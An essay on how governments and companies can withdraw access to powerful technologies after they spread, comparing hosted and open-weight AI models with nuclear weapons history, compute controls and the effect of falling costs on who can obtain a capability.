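# Restricting access to powerful technologies after they have spread

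## What it means to restrict a technology that has already spread

Restricting a technology after it has spread means reducing access to something many people already own or can do. Governments have tried this with firearms, drugs and industrial chemicals, and are now trying it with artificial intelligence (AI).

Two recent AI cases show how much a company's power to withdraw a technology depends on whether it controls the copies. The AI company Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026 and disabled two of its Claude models for every customer that evening, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, so customers could not keep using them. Google could not do the same with Gemma, a model that had fabricated criminal allegations against the US senator Marsha Blackburn. In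 2025 Google took Gemma off AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but it had also published Gemma for download, and developers had already built copies into hundreds of other applications. Those copies stayed in use, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

Restricting a technology that has already spread raises three questions: whether anyone can withdraw access, whether falling costs defeat the restriction even if the first withdrawal works, and what decides whether a restriction holds. Falling costs can weaken a control even when nobody evades it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an "access effect": as developers get more out of each unit of computing power, actors with moderate budgets can afford a capability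 that only the largest investor could afford before.

### How AI models are trained, hosted and published

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. During training, an algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The heaviest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. This computing power is usually called compute. Running the finished model to get an answer, called inference, also needs compute, but a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the amount used in training.

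After training a model, the developer decides who gets the weights. There are many arrangements between fully closed and fully open, but control depends most on whether the weights leave the developer's computers. With a hosted model, they stay there. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the provider runs the model and sends back only the answer. The provider can turn a customer away, watch for misuse or roll back a release. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own or rented machines, alter them and pass on copies. The developer cannot see what people do with these copies, and a safety fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights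 later but cannot take them back afterwards.

Even when anyone can download the largest open-weight models, running and modifying them takes substantial compute and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier therefore lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Access to compute remains a point of control after the weights are published. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas chips are physical objects with a very concentrated supply chain, so an authority can detect, count and withhold them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.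 A chokepoint is an input or service that a capability requires and that few suppliers control.

Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A customer who loses access to a hosted model may therefore soon find an open-weight substitute that achieves the same effect.

### Capability, access and reversibility

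A capability is the ability to produce a given effect. AI researchers usually use the word for the tasks a model can perform and how well it performs them. Controlling a technology, however, concerns what a person, firm or state can do, which may depend on a combination of knowledge, skill, materials, equipment and running services. Someone who has the weights of a very large model but no suitable chips can do little with them. Other capabilities depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on through practice and never fully write down.

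Access is an actor's practical ability to use a capability at a price the actor can pay, so a steep price rise takes access away from some people even where the law forbids nothing. Diffusion is the spread of access from a few actors to many. A ban denies access to everyone, while rationing uses a rule to allow only some actors, uses or quantities, as prescriptions do for medicines. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can withdraw access after it has spread, how much money and effort that takes, and how long the withdrawal lasts.

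Cases in which a technology never arrived are easy to mistake for successful restriction. In *Paths Untaken*, Matthijs Maas (2022) uses "restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment, and collects a long list of examples. The physicist Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. Maas argues that people underrate restraint because they remember the weapons that appeared and forget the ones that did not. That seems right, but these cases are weak evidence about withdrawing a technology that has already spread, because in most of them nobody had a working stock to surrender or was used to having the technology.

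Keeping a technology secret from the start is also different from restricting it after it has spread. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) describes how Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations that might use it to repair security flaws. No one lost access they already had. In such a case, the developer has to guard one thing in a few places, which is much easier than finding many existing users and persuading or compelling them to give it up.

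People sometimes stop using a technology even though no one has restricted it. In the 1900s, electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. According to Maas, they lost it because buyers came to see combustion engines as more masculine and liked the idea of touring. If a person who still wants the old technology can get it at roughly the old price, use has fallen but access has not. When a ban and a good replacement arrive together, it is hard to say how much the ban contributed to the fall in use.

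### What a restriction acts on

Most rules act on new supply, although the existing stock causes most of the difficulty. A standard for new cars, for example, leaves the old ones on the road until their owners scrap them. If a fraction *d* of the stock drops out each year and nothing replaces it, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *d*)^*t*. With a tenth dropping out each year, 59% remains after five years and 35% after ten. If government buybacks or confiscation raise the yearly loss to 30%, 17% remains after five years. For a file of model weights, *d* is close to zero and the owner can make more copies, so the stock can grow even after the original supplier stops distributing it.

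Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can still take one down, which cuts off the easiest source of new copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a determined person can look for a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

A cut in supply takes effect sooner for a consumable good than for a durable one, because a consumable runs out and its user has to go back to the supplier, while a durable good keeps working for years after it is bought. Many capabilities need both, as a rifle that lasts for decades needs cartridges, and then the consumable is usually the better one to restrict. Access to a hosted model is almost entirely consumable, since the provider produces each answer on request and the customer cannot store up the ability to get more. But customers can keep the answers,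 and developers can train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Some of a hosted model's ability can therefore end up in weights that its provider does not control.

It also matters whether the aim is to withdraw access from everyone or only from some people. Governments often want selective withdrawal, which spares useful work, but somebody has to be able to tell the permitted users from the rest. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), to consider whether they needed internal controls for establishing users' nationality. Selective withdrawal can also be evaded, because people who keep their access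 can resell it or use it on someone else's behalf. A total ban avoids the need to sort users and makes any continued use suspect, but it gives every harmless user a reason to oppose it.

### Success as a matter of degree

Hardly any restriction reaches everyone it aims at, so it is more useful to ask how many actors lost access, how much harder access became for the rest, and how long these effects lasted than to ask whether the restriction "worked". Access can become harder by requiring more money, time, effort or skill, or by carrying a greater risk of punishment. Removing a model from a public website might stop many people from getting it, since most casual users give up, but barely hinder a skilled user, who loses perhaps an afternoon.

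Which actors lose access can matter more than how many. Suppose a control stops 95 of every 100 users. If the harm comes from carelessness spread evenly across all users, the control prevents most of it. If the harm comes from a few determined attackers who are among the remaining five, the control prevents very little of it, and the other 95 still lose the use of the technology. Similarly, a two-year delay helps a great deal if defenders use it to repair the weakness that attackers would have exploited, but not much otherwise.

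None of these measures includes the cost of the restriction itself, which may not be worth imposing even if it takes access away from nearly everybody. The British scholar David Collingridge, whose work from the late 1970s to the early 1990s dealt with how societies can steer technology, used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report that he judged controllability by efficacy, cost and timeliness together.

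### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge is best known for explaining, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), why attempts at control so often come late. Early in a technology's life, society could still change its course cheaply but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. As Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). By the time the harms are visible, change has become slow and expensive.

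A technology becomes harder to control later because people and firms arrange their affairs around it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses that groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control politically. Collingridge also thought that scale made the problem worse. The warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and nuclear power had all of them. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that come in many small units, because a society can abandon one that proves to be a mistake without writing off a large investment.

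This advice is partly misleading when the goal is to withdraw access. A hosted AI model depends on enormous data centres, yet its provider can cut it off in an evening. The obstacle is the customers who rely on it, and in June 2026 there can't have been many, since Anthropic had released the two models only three days earlier, according to Asia Times. A downloaded model has almost none of Collingridge's warning signs. It is small and costs little to store, but it is hard to recall because many people hold copies. A technology may face either obstacle, dependence or copying, without the other.

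*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that forty years of experience refute the strictest form of the dilemma, in which effective control is impossible. Industrial democracies reduced many kinds of pollution long after the sources had multiplied, because scientists already understood the flows of material and energy that carried the harm. Civil aviation became very safe, even though its worst failures are rare and hard to predict, because a limited number of competent organisations run it and engineers built in layers of protection. The article finds control harder where a technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which fairly describes general-purpose AI. The successes it describes mostly made a technology less harmful to use. Cleaner cars, for example, reduced pollution while people kept driving. These cases are good evidence that harm can be controlled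 late, but much weaker evidence that anyone can take a technology away from people who have it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's problem. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A hosted model becomes harder to control gradually, as more customers come to depend on it, whereas an open-weight model becomes harder to control mostly on the day its weights are published, before people outside the company have had much chance to discover what it can do. Developers can postpone that day by releasing a model in stages to progressively larger groups, which gives them time to find dangerous flaws while they can still decide to withhold the weights.

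## Which parts of a capability can be taken back

Most capabilities combine components that are easy to copy or hide with others that are much harder. A published AI model's weights, for example, are easier to copy and hide than the chips that run them. The main components are written knowledge, tacit knowledge, materials, equipment, digital copies and running services. Removing any of these is one problem, and checking that it is gone is another. Checking matters most between rivals, since a state will rarely give up a weapon unless it can tell that others have done the same.

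### What withdrawing each component requires

To withdraw written knowledge after publication, an authority would have to find every copy and stop people who had read one from writing it down again. An inspector could not show that nobody had kept a copy. Trying to withdraw the knowledge can also make matters worse. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article of conjectures about the hydrogen bomb, but failed to prevent publication. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the case drew attention to the article, in effect confirmed some of its inferences, and made collecting such information a libertarian cause.

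Tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it stop practising, retire and die without training successors. An authority can end the practice and the training, but then it has to wait for the knowledge to disappear. Inspectors can see whether a laboratory still recruits and runs tests, but they can't measure what a retired engineer could still do. For AI research, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments could track researchers and interview them regularly, though this would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

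Materials are easier to take back because an authority can collect, guard or destroy them, as governments have done with reactor fuel and smallpox stocks. A person who has given up a material must then make or buy more. Inspectors can compare what a plant produced with what remains, but this works badly for undeclared stocks.

Equipment is easiest to control when it is large and has few other uses. Before 1991, Iraq bought much of the equipment for its nuclear weapons programme from Western companies, although some of its attempted purchases failed. AI chips have many harmless uses, but Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, where inspectors could find it. Smuggled chips are harder to find because they may leave no formal records. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let inspectors from a rival state confirm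 it, but it would lose all the income the chips were earning.

Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Later, companies sold machines that ran the reaction, and users only had to learn to operate them. Once such machines are available, keeping skilled people away from a would-be user achieves much less.

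A running service is the easiest part of a capability to withdraw, because its provider can stop supplying it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Customers notice at once because their requests fail. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether the provider still runs the model for its own staff.

Digital copies last as long as written knowledge and take less expertise to use. A reader has to understand a physics paper to apply it, but anyone with a suitable computer can run a model from a file of its weights without knowing how the model works.

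### The argument for "uninventing" nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense" if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers. A state could still build them later, but it would have to reinvent much of the craft.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that widely stored documents survive anything short of social catastrophe, but skills decay without practice. Relearning a lost skill may be as hard as learning it the first time, since no complete set of instructions exists. If making a bomb depends heavily on skill, a long enough gap in bomb-making, perhaps two generations, would destroy skills that the surviving documents could not replace. They took no position on whether such a gap was desirable or likely. They set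 out to show that bomb-making depends on skill heavily enough for the argument to hold.

Some of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had known most of the necessary physics at the start but had badly underestimated the engineering.

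MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they described these as approximations and had to correct them against explosive tests. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured yield. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook and had given up.

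Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive for stressing their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists. Events after 1958, when the United States stopped testing for three years, give the designers' claim some support. Interviewees recalled that staff increasingly believed their calculations, especially as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons.

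The spread of nuclear weapons suggests that a good written description of a working weapon is not enough to copy it quickly. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for it, and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain, which had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, took five. China had no such veterans and took about nine. US officials say that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan needed several years to master.

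These times are a poor measure of tacit knowledge alone, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, usually a much bigger job than designing the weapon, and some had less money or urgency than others. A better comparison is the second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. It opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the national stock of nuclear material, but had no successful test until March 1955. This comparison is also imperfect, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying. The first tests of the overseas programmes also all seem to have worked, which is some evidence against the view that the skill is very hard to recreate.

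Iraq's experience suggests that the older history is still relevant despite modern equipment. Iraq's nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, computing power and published research, but had still not produced a bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the delay to a shortage of skilled people. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also forced the programme onto a harder route to nuclear material.

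Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not, and would waste less effort on dead ends. They also accept that relevant skills would survive in the nuclear power industry and in work on conventional explosives, and that the history cannot rule out an easier way to build a crude weapon, because nearly every known programme had aimed at a sophisticated arsenal. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accepted that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

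These concessions make "uninvention" a misleading word. The evidence supports only a delay of uncertain length, which would be longer for advanced weapons than for simple ones. Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reaches much the same view. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" because it makes a programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

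### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory began to test how far a newcomer could get with published sources alone. It asked two physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a credible nuclear weapon. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, with "Nth country" meaning whichever state might be next to acquire the bomb.

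The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified US documents, reports that the physicists could use unclassified computing and technical support but had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that when the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. The work ended in April 1967, after about three person-years. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, eventually told the team that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

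Most retellings overstate how certain it is that the design would have worked. The government has censored the main conclusions of the laboratory's report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that in the surviving fragments of Livermore's review, the reviewers doubted the physicists' confidence in their predicted yield. He concludes that the experiment doesn't prove that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Papers that the National Security Archive published in 2025 suggest that the design would have worked. A State Department notice called it "workable", and Frank told officials in classified briefings that the experiment had succeeded. The calculations behind these statements remain secret, and nobody built the device.

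If the design was sound, three beginners working part-time did in three years something that professional designers said took up to ten years to learn. The most likely explanation is that the professionals were thinking of compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error, while the beginners needed only something that an aircraft or truck could carry. This would seriously weaken the uninvention argument for simple weapons, where MacKenzie and Spinardi had already conceded most.

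The experiment provides much less evidence about production, because the physicists stopped at a paper design. Most of the Soviet and British trouble had come in turning a known design into working parts. The Livermore report assumed that the Nth country would have factories and a test site, and it listed plutonium production as the major expense, requiring a plant that would cost about $60 million and employ several hundred people. The team was also far from typical. Its members ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Experts also answered their test questions, whereas a country working alone would have had to get the answers by experiment.

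Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was nuclear material, not scientific know-how. This is probably right about designing a weapon on paper, but too strong about the whole effort to build one. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. If a few able physicists could already produce a basic design, much of the difference must come from the difficulty of obtaining material and building the weapon, and from governments' decisions not to try.

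### Why rebuilding must be slow and visible

In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted "irreversibility" as one of their principles for disarmament. Taken literally, it is unattainable. A background paper from Wilton Park (2023), a British conference centre for international policy, says it is difficult to conceive of a state that could never rebuild its programme, because the expertise will last for generations and civil nuclear power keeps much of the infrastructure in place. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, define it more practically, by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. Their scale runs from a state that dismantles its weapons but keeps the components and factories to one that gives up the weapons and all means of producing them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, would extend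 the scale to civil reactors, since a state that has them could rearm more easily.

Rebuilding a capability undoes its withdrawal, so anyone planning a withdrawal has to study how the other side would rebuild. The withdrawal holds against a determined rebuilder only if rebuilding takes longer than the total time other states need to detect it and then respond effectively. If rebuilding takes four years, detection one and response two, other states have a year to spare. If better equipment cuts rebuilding to two years and the other times stay the same, the rebuilder finishes a year before they can respond effectively.

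A delay is worth having even when it falls well short of uninvention. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, and think intelligence agencies might well detect a rebuilding effort in time, especially if the state also had to produce new nuclear material. US intelligence knew South Africa's covert programme well, even though it was small. Iraq's programme shows the risk of relying on detection. Dennis thinks agencies misjudged it because they did not expect Iraq to go back to methods from the 1940s.

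How long the delay lasts depends on what the state keeps. Ritchie borrows a distinction between "weak" decline, in which production stops but the people, plants and organisations remain, and "strong" decline, in which these are gone or no longer fit together. The United States underwent some of this decline in the 1990s without intending to disarm. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War, careers in the field became less attractive and the laboratories lost expertise, until the government stepped in to reverse the trend. Skills can evidently erode even in a rich state that wants to keep them. But a government that still has the institutions can repair the loss, and a newly disarmed state would still have them for years.

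### Why nobody can verify that weights have been deleted

With trained weights, *R* can be close to zero, because someone who has kept a copy can load it onto suitable chips instead of rebuilding the model. Taking the capability back therefore depends on eliminating every copy. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that no one can currently prove to another state that all the copies are gone, even if the developer really has deleted them.

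Taking back a leading model is difficult even before anyone steals or publishes it, because ordinary training leaves copies across a data centre. Developers train the model on many chips at once, with many instances of the weights on different hardware, and save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Tamper-proof logs of the training would help, but an attacker might still extract weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, and the developer could secretly copy the weights much more easily than an outsider could. Surveillance that starts after training may start too late, because someone may already have taken a copy.

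The weights of the largest open models are expensive to produce but take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

Deleting every copy of a model's weights is hard even if inspectors rarely miss one. If there are 100 copies, and inspectors have a 99% chance of finding each one independently of the others, the chance that they find all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Missing a single copy leaves its owner with the whole model and the ability to make another hundred copies, whereas missing 1% of a stock of plutonium leaves only 1% of the material, which may or may not be enough for a weapon.

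As a fallback, controlling chips works much better against training than against use. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of a few. A training run on that scale is slow and hard to hide, so in principle inspectors could catch a state that was starting again from scratch. A few chips running an old model could sit in an ordinary office. Serving millions of users takes far more hardware, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily get a small cluster.

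Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of any model they could not tolerate in use, because containing it afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters of chips. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but they could not be sure they had succeeded.

The argument is convincing about proof between distrustful states, but deletion can still be useful. Most harmful uses do not involve a state hiding a copy from inspectors. A company that deletes an unpublished dangerous model leaves fewer copies for thieves to steal, and its own government may be satisfied with records, inspections and penalties for lying. Barnett accepts that the approach is less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance. The lack of proof therefore matters more when a single surviving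 copy could do more damage.

The ratings below assume that the component has already spread beyond its first owner.

| Component | Ease of withdrawal | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Running services | Easy: the provider stops supplying them | Easy for customers; hard for outsiders to rule out private use |
| Materials | Moderate: collect or destroy known stocks and control new production | Fairly easy with good production records; hard for undeclared stocks |
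| Equipment | Moderate if large and specialised; hard if small or widely used | Fairly easy for large sites; hard for small or smuggled items |
| Tacit knowledge | Slow: end practice and training, then wait for decades | Partial: inspectors can observe training and testing, but not remaining skill |
| Written knowledge | Nearly impossible after wide publication | Nearly impossible |
| Digital copies | Nearly impossible after publication or theft | No known method of proving that every copy has gone |

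## How falling costs widen access

A control that works by keeping a capability expensive stops working once the cost falls. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Far more people could then afford to do it, even though no law had changed and nobody had leaked anything.

### Access and performance effects

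In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown trace the falling cost of training AI models to two sources. One is the number of calculations a dollar buys, which doubled about every two years for AI chips between 2006 and 2021. The other is algorithmic efficiency, which determines how good a model developers can train with a given number of calculations. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the number of calculations needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet.

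An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) calculations, which produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

Greater efficiency lets more actors afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives an actor who spends the same amount as before a better model (the performance effect). A discovery that lets a small laboratory catch up with last year's best model therefore usually lets the richest laboratory move further ahead.

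Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate how access widens by comparing when a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual gain "Capability X", which appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The large investor gets there first, because at any given time the biggest spender can get the best-performing model. The company follows after further gains in efficiency, and the individual later still. A dangerous capability that needs a high-performing model should spread in the same order. A government that watches the few largest developers would then usually learn of the capability before most people could reproduce it.

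Large investors keep raising their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The leading developers also keep many of their best algorithms secret, so smaller actors miss part of the gain in efficiency.

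This order has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, so a specialised model with a dangerous use might first appear in a modestly funded laboratory. A large developer can also fail to notice a dangerous capability in its own model, and outsiders may discover it after release. On some tasks, performance reaches a ceiling and everyone else can catch up with the leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra spending barely improved them. If the leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them, others do not have to wait for training costs to fall.

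### How long a high price keeps an actor out

Suppose a capability costs *C* today and its cost falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*^*t*. An actor with a budget *B* can afford it once this equals *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*) years.

If a model costs $100 million to train and that cost falls threefold a year, an actor with $1 million has to wait about 4.2 years to afford it. The wait is 2 years if the cost falls tenfold a year and 1.1 years if it falls sixtyfold. Threefold and sixtyfold are the lowest and highest of the published estimates that Barnett cites for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. The highest estimate is 20 times the lowest, but the longest wait is less than four times the shortest because the formula uses logarithms.

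| Budget | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

Each tenfold cut in budget delays access by the same amount of time. An individual with $10,000 has a thousandth of the budget of a company with $10 million, but if costs fall tenfold each year (*g* = 10), the individual gets the capability only three years later.

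By the same arithmetic, a government gains little time by making a capability more expensive. A control that multiplies the cost by *k*, for example by forcing buyers to use smugglers, delays everyone by ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years. Doubling the cost delays them by seven or eight months at *g* = 3 and only two months at *g* = 60. To keep the same actors out permanently, the control would have to multiply the cost by *g* again every year.

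The formula leaves out several things. Barnett's figures cover the amount of compute, not its price. If the number of calculations per dollar also doubles every two years, a threefold fall in compute becomes a 4.2-fold fall in cost, and the $1 million actor waits 3.2 years instead of 4.2. An actor with a growing budget also gains access sooner. But other actors can't use an algorithm that its inventor keeps secret, so *g* may be lower for a small actor than for the leading companies.

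### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Several proposals for controlling AI set a legal limit on training compute, because an inspector can measure compute before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Under the plan Barnett analyses, states would prohibit training runs above the limit and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.

Suppose a government decides that models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations are harmless, and sets the limit there. (GPT-4 was the first model to exceed that amount.) If algorithms improve by a factor *g* each year, a model that once needed 10^25 calculations will need 10^25/*g*^*t* after *t* years. After two years, that is about 1.1 × 10^24 calculations at *g* = 3, or 10^23 at *g* = 10. If the limit hasn't changed, a developer can then legally train a model that it was supposed to rule out. To keep ruling out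 the same models, the limit has to fall by the same factor *g* each year.

Each reduction in the compute limit brings smaller clusters and more organisations under the rule, which makes it more intrusive and harder to enforce. Barnett expects that if algorithms keep improving, controlling AI through compute will eventually become infeasible, for instance if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Developers might also get round the limit by spreading one training run over many small, legal clusters. They can also make a finished model more capable by running it longer on each problem, which uses no training compute.

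The other option is to slow *g* by restricting research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to delay AI for more than a few months. Compliance would be hard to verify, particularly once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing from their controls, partly to protect privacy. This is sensible while only huge clusters can produce dangerous models. But if algorithms keep improving, small clusters will eventually be able to produce models with the same capabilities, and governments will have to either inspect those clusters or let the capabilities spread.

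A limit meant to identify the developers at the frontier does not have to fall. The largest training runs will usually be the first to produce a new danger, so a regulator who mainly wants early warning can keep watching those, and could even raise the limit as spending grows.

### Inputs whose price does not fall

A capability's cost is the sum of the costs of its inputs, whose prices do not all move together, but the formula uses a single price for the whole capability. If one input costs a constant *F*, and the combined cost of the others starts at *V* and falls by a factor of *g* each year, the total cost after *t* years is *F* + *V*/*g*^*t*.

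Suppose $5 million of the original $100 million pays for an input whose price stays the same, perhaps a scarce material or a specialised plant, and the other $95 million falls threefold a year. After four years, the falling part is about $1.2 million and the total is $6.2 million. The total never drops below $5 million, so the actor with $1 million can never get in, however fast the algorithms improve. An actor with $10 million still gets in, but after 2.7 years instead of 2.1.

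The input whose cost stayed constant rose from 5% of the total cost to about 80% in four years. An authority that restricts whatever costs the most today could therefore end up guarding something that is about to become cheap. Similarly, in the Nth Country Experiment, designing a nuclear weapon was cheap, but a plutonium plant would still have been expensive.

A cost above an actor's budget keeps the actor out for good only if the budget stays the same, nobody finds a substitute for the expensive input, and the actor can't borrow or rent it. Borrowing or renting is often possible with equipment.

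Once a developer releases an AI model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. Users still have to pay for hardware and electricity, and they need the skill to run the model. Eight Nvidia B200 chips together have enough memory for the largest open models. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of a B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November 2026. At that price, renting eight would cost about $1,800 a day, or $670,000 a year.

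The $1 million actor can therefore run a copy all year, and many individuals could afford one for a day or two, but neither could run thousands of copies at once. Running costs therefore give a good deal of protection against harms that require volume, such as attacking many thousands of computer systems at the same time, but little when one good answer is enough to cause harm. Smaller models reduce even this protection. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

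Running a finished model takes less skill than training one, since the developer has already done the hardest work. For many kinds of harm, the inputs that remain expensive or scarce are physical. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen even when a model has supplied the knowledge. Better algorithms do not directly make such equipment or materials cheaper, but they might reduce the skill needed to use them.

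### How steady the fall has been

The formula assumes that costs fall by the same factor every year. Recent measurements show a rapid but uneven fall, and its size depends heavily on what researchers measure. Most of these studies also concern the price of using a model rather than the cost of training one. Lower prices let more people use a hosted model, but its provider can still cut them off, whereas lower training costs let more people build models that no provider controls.

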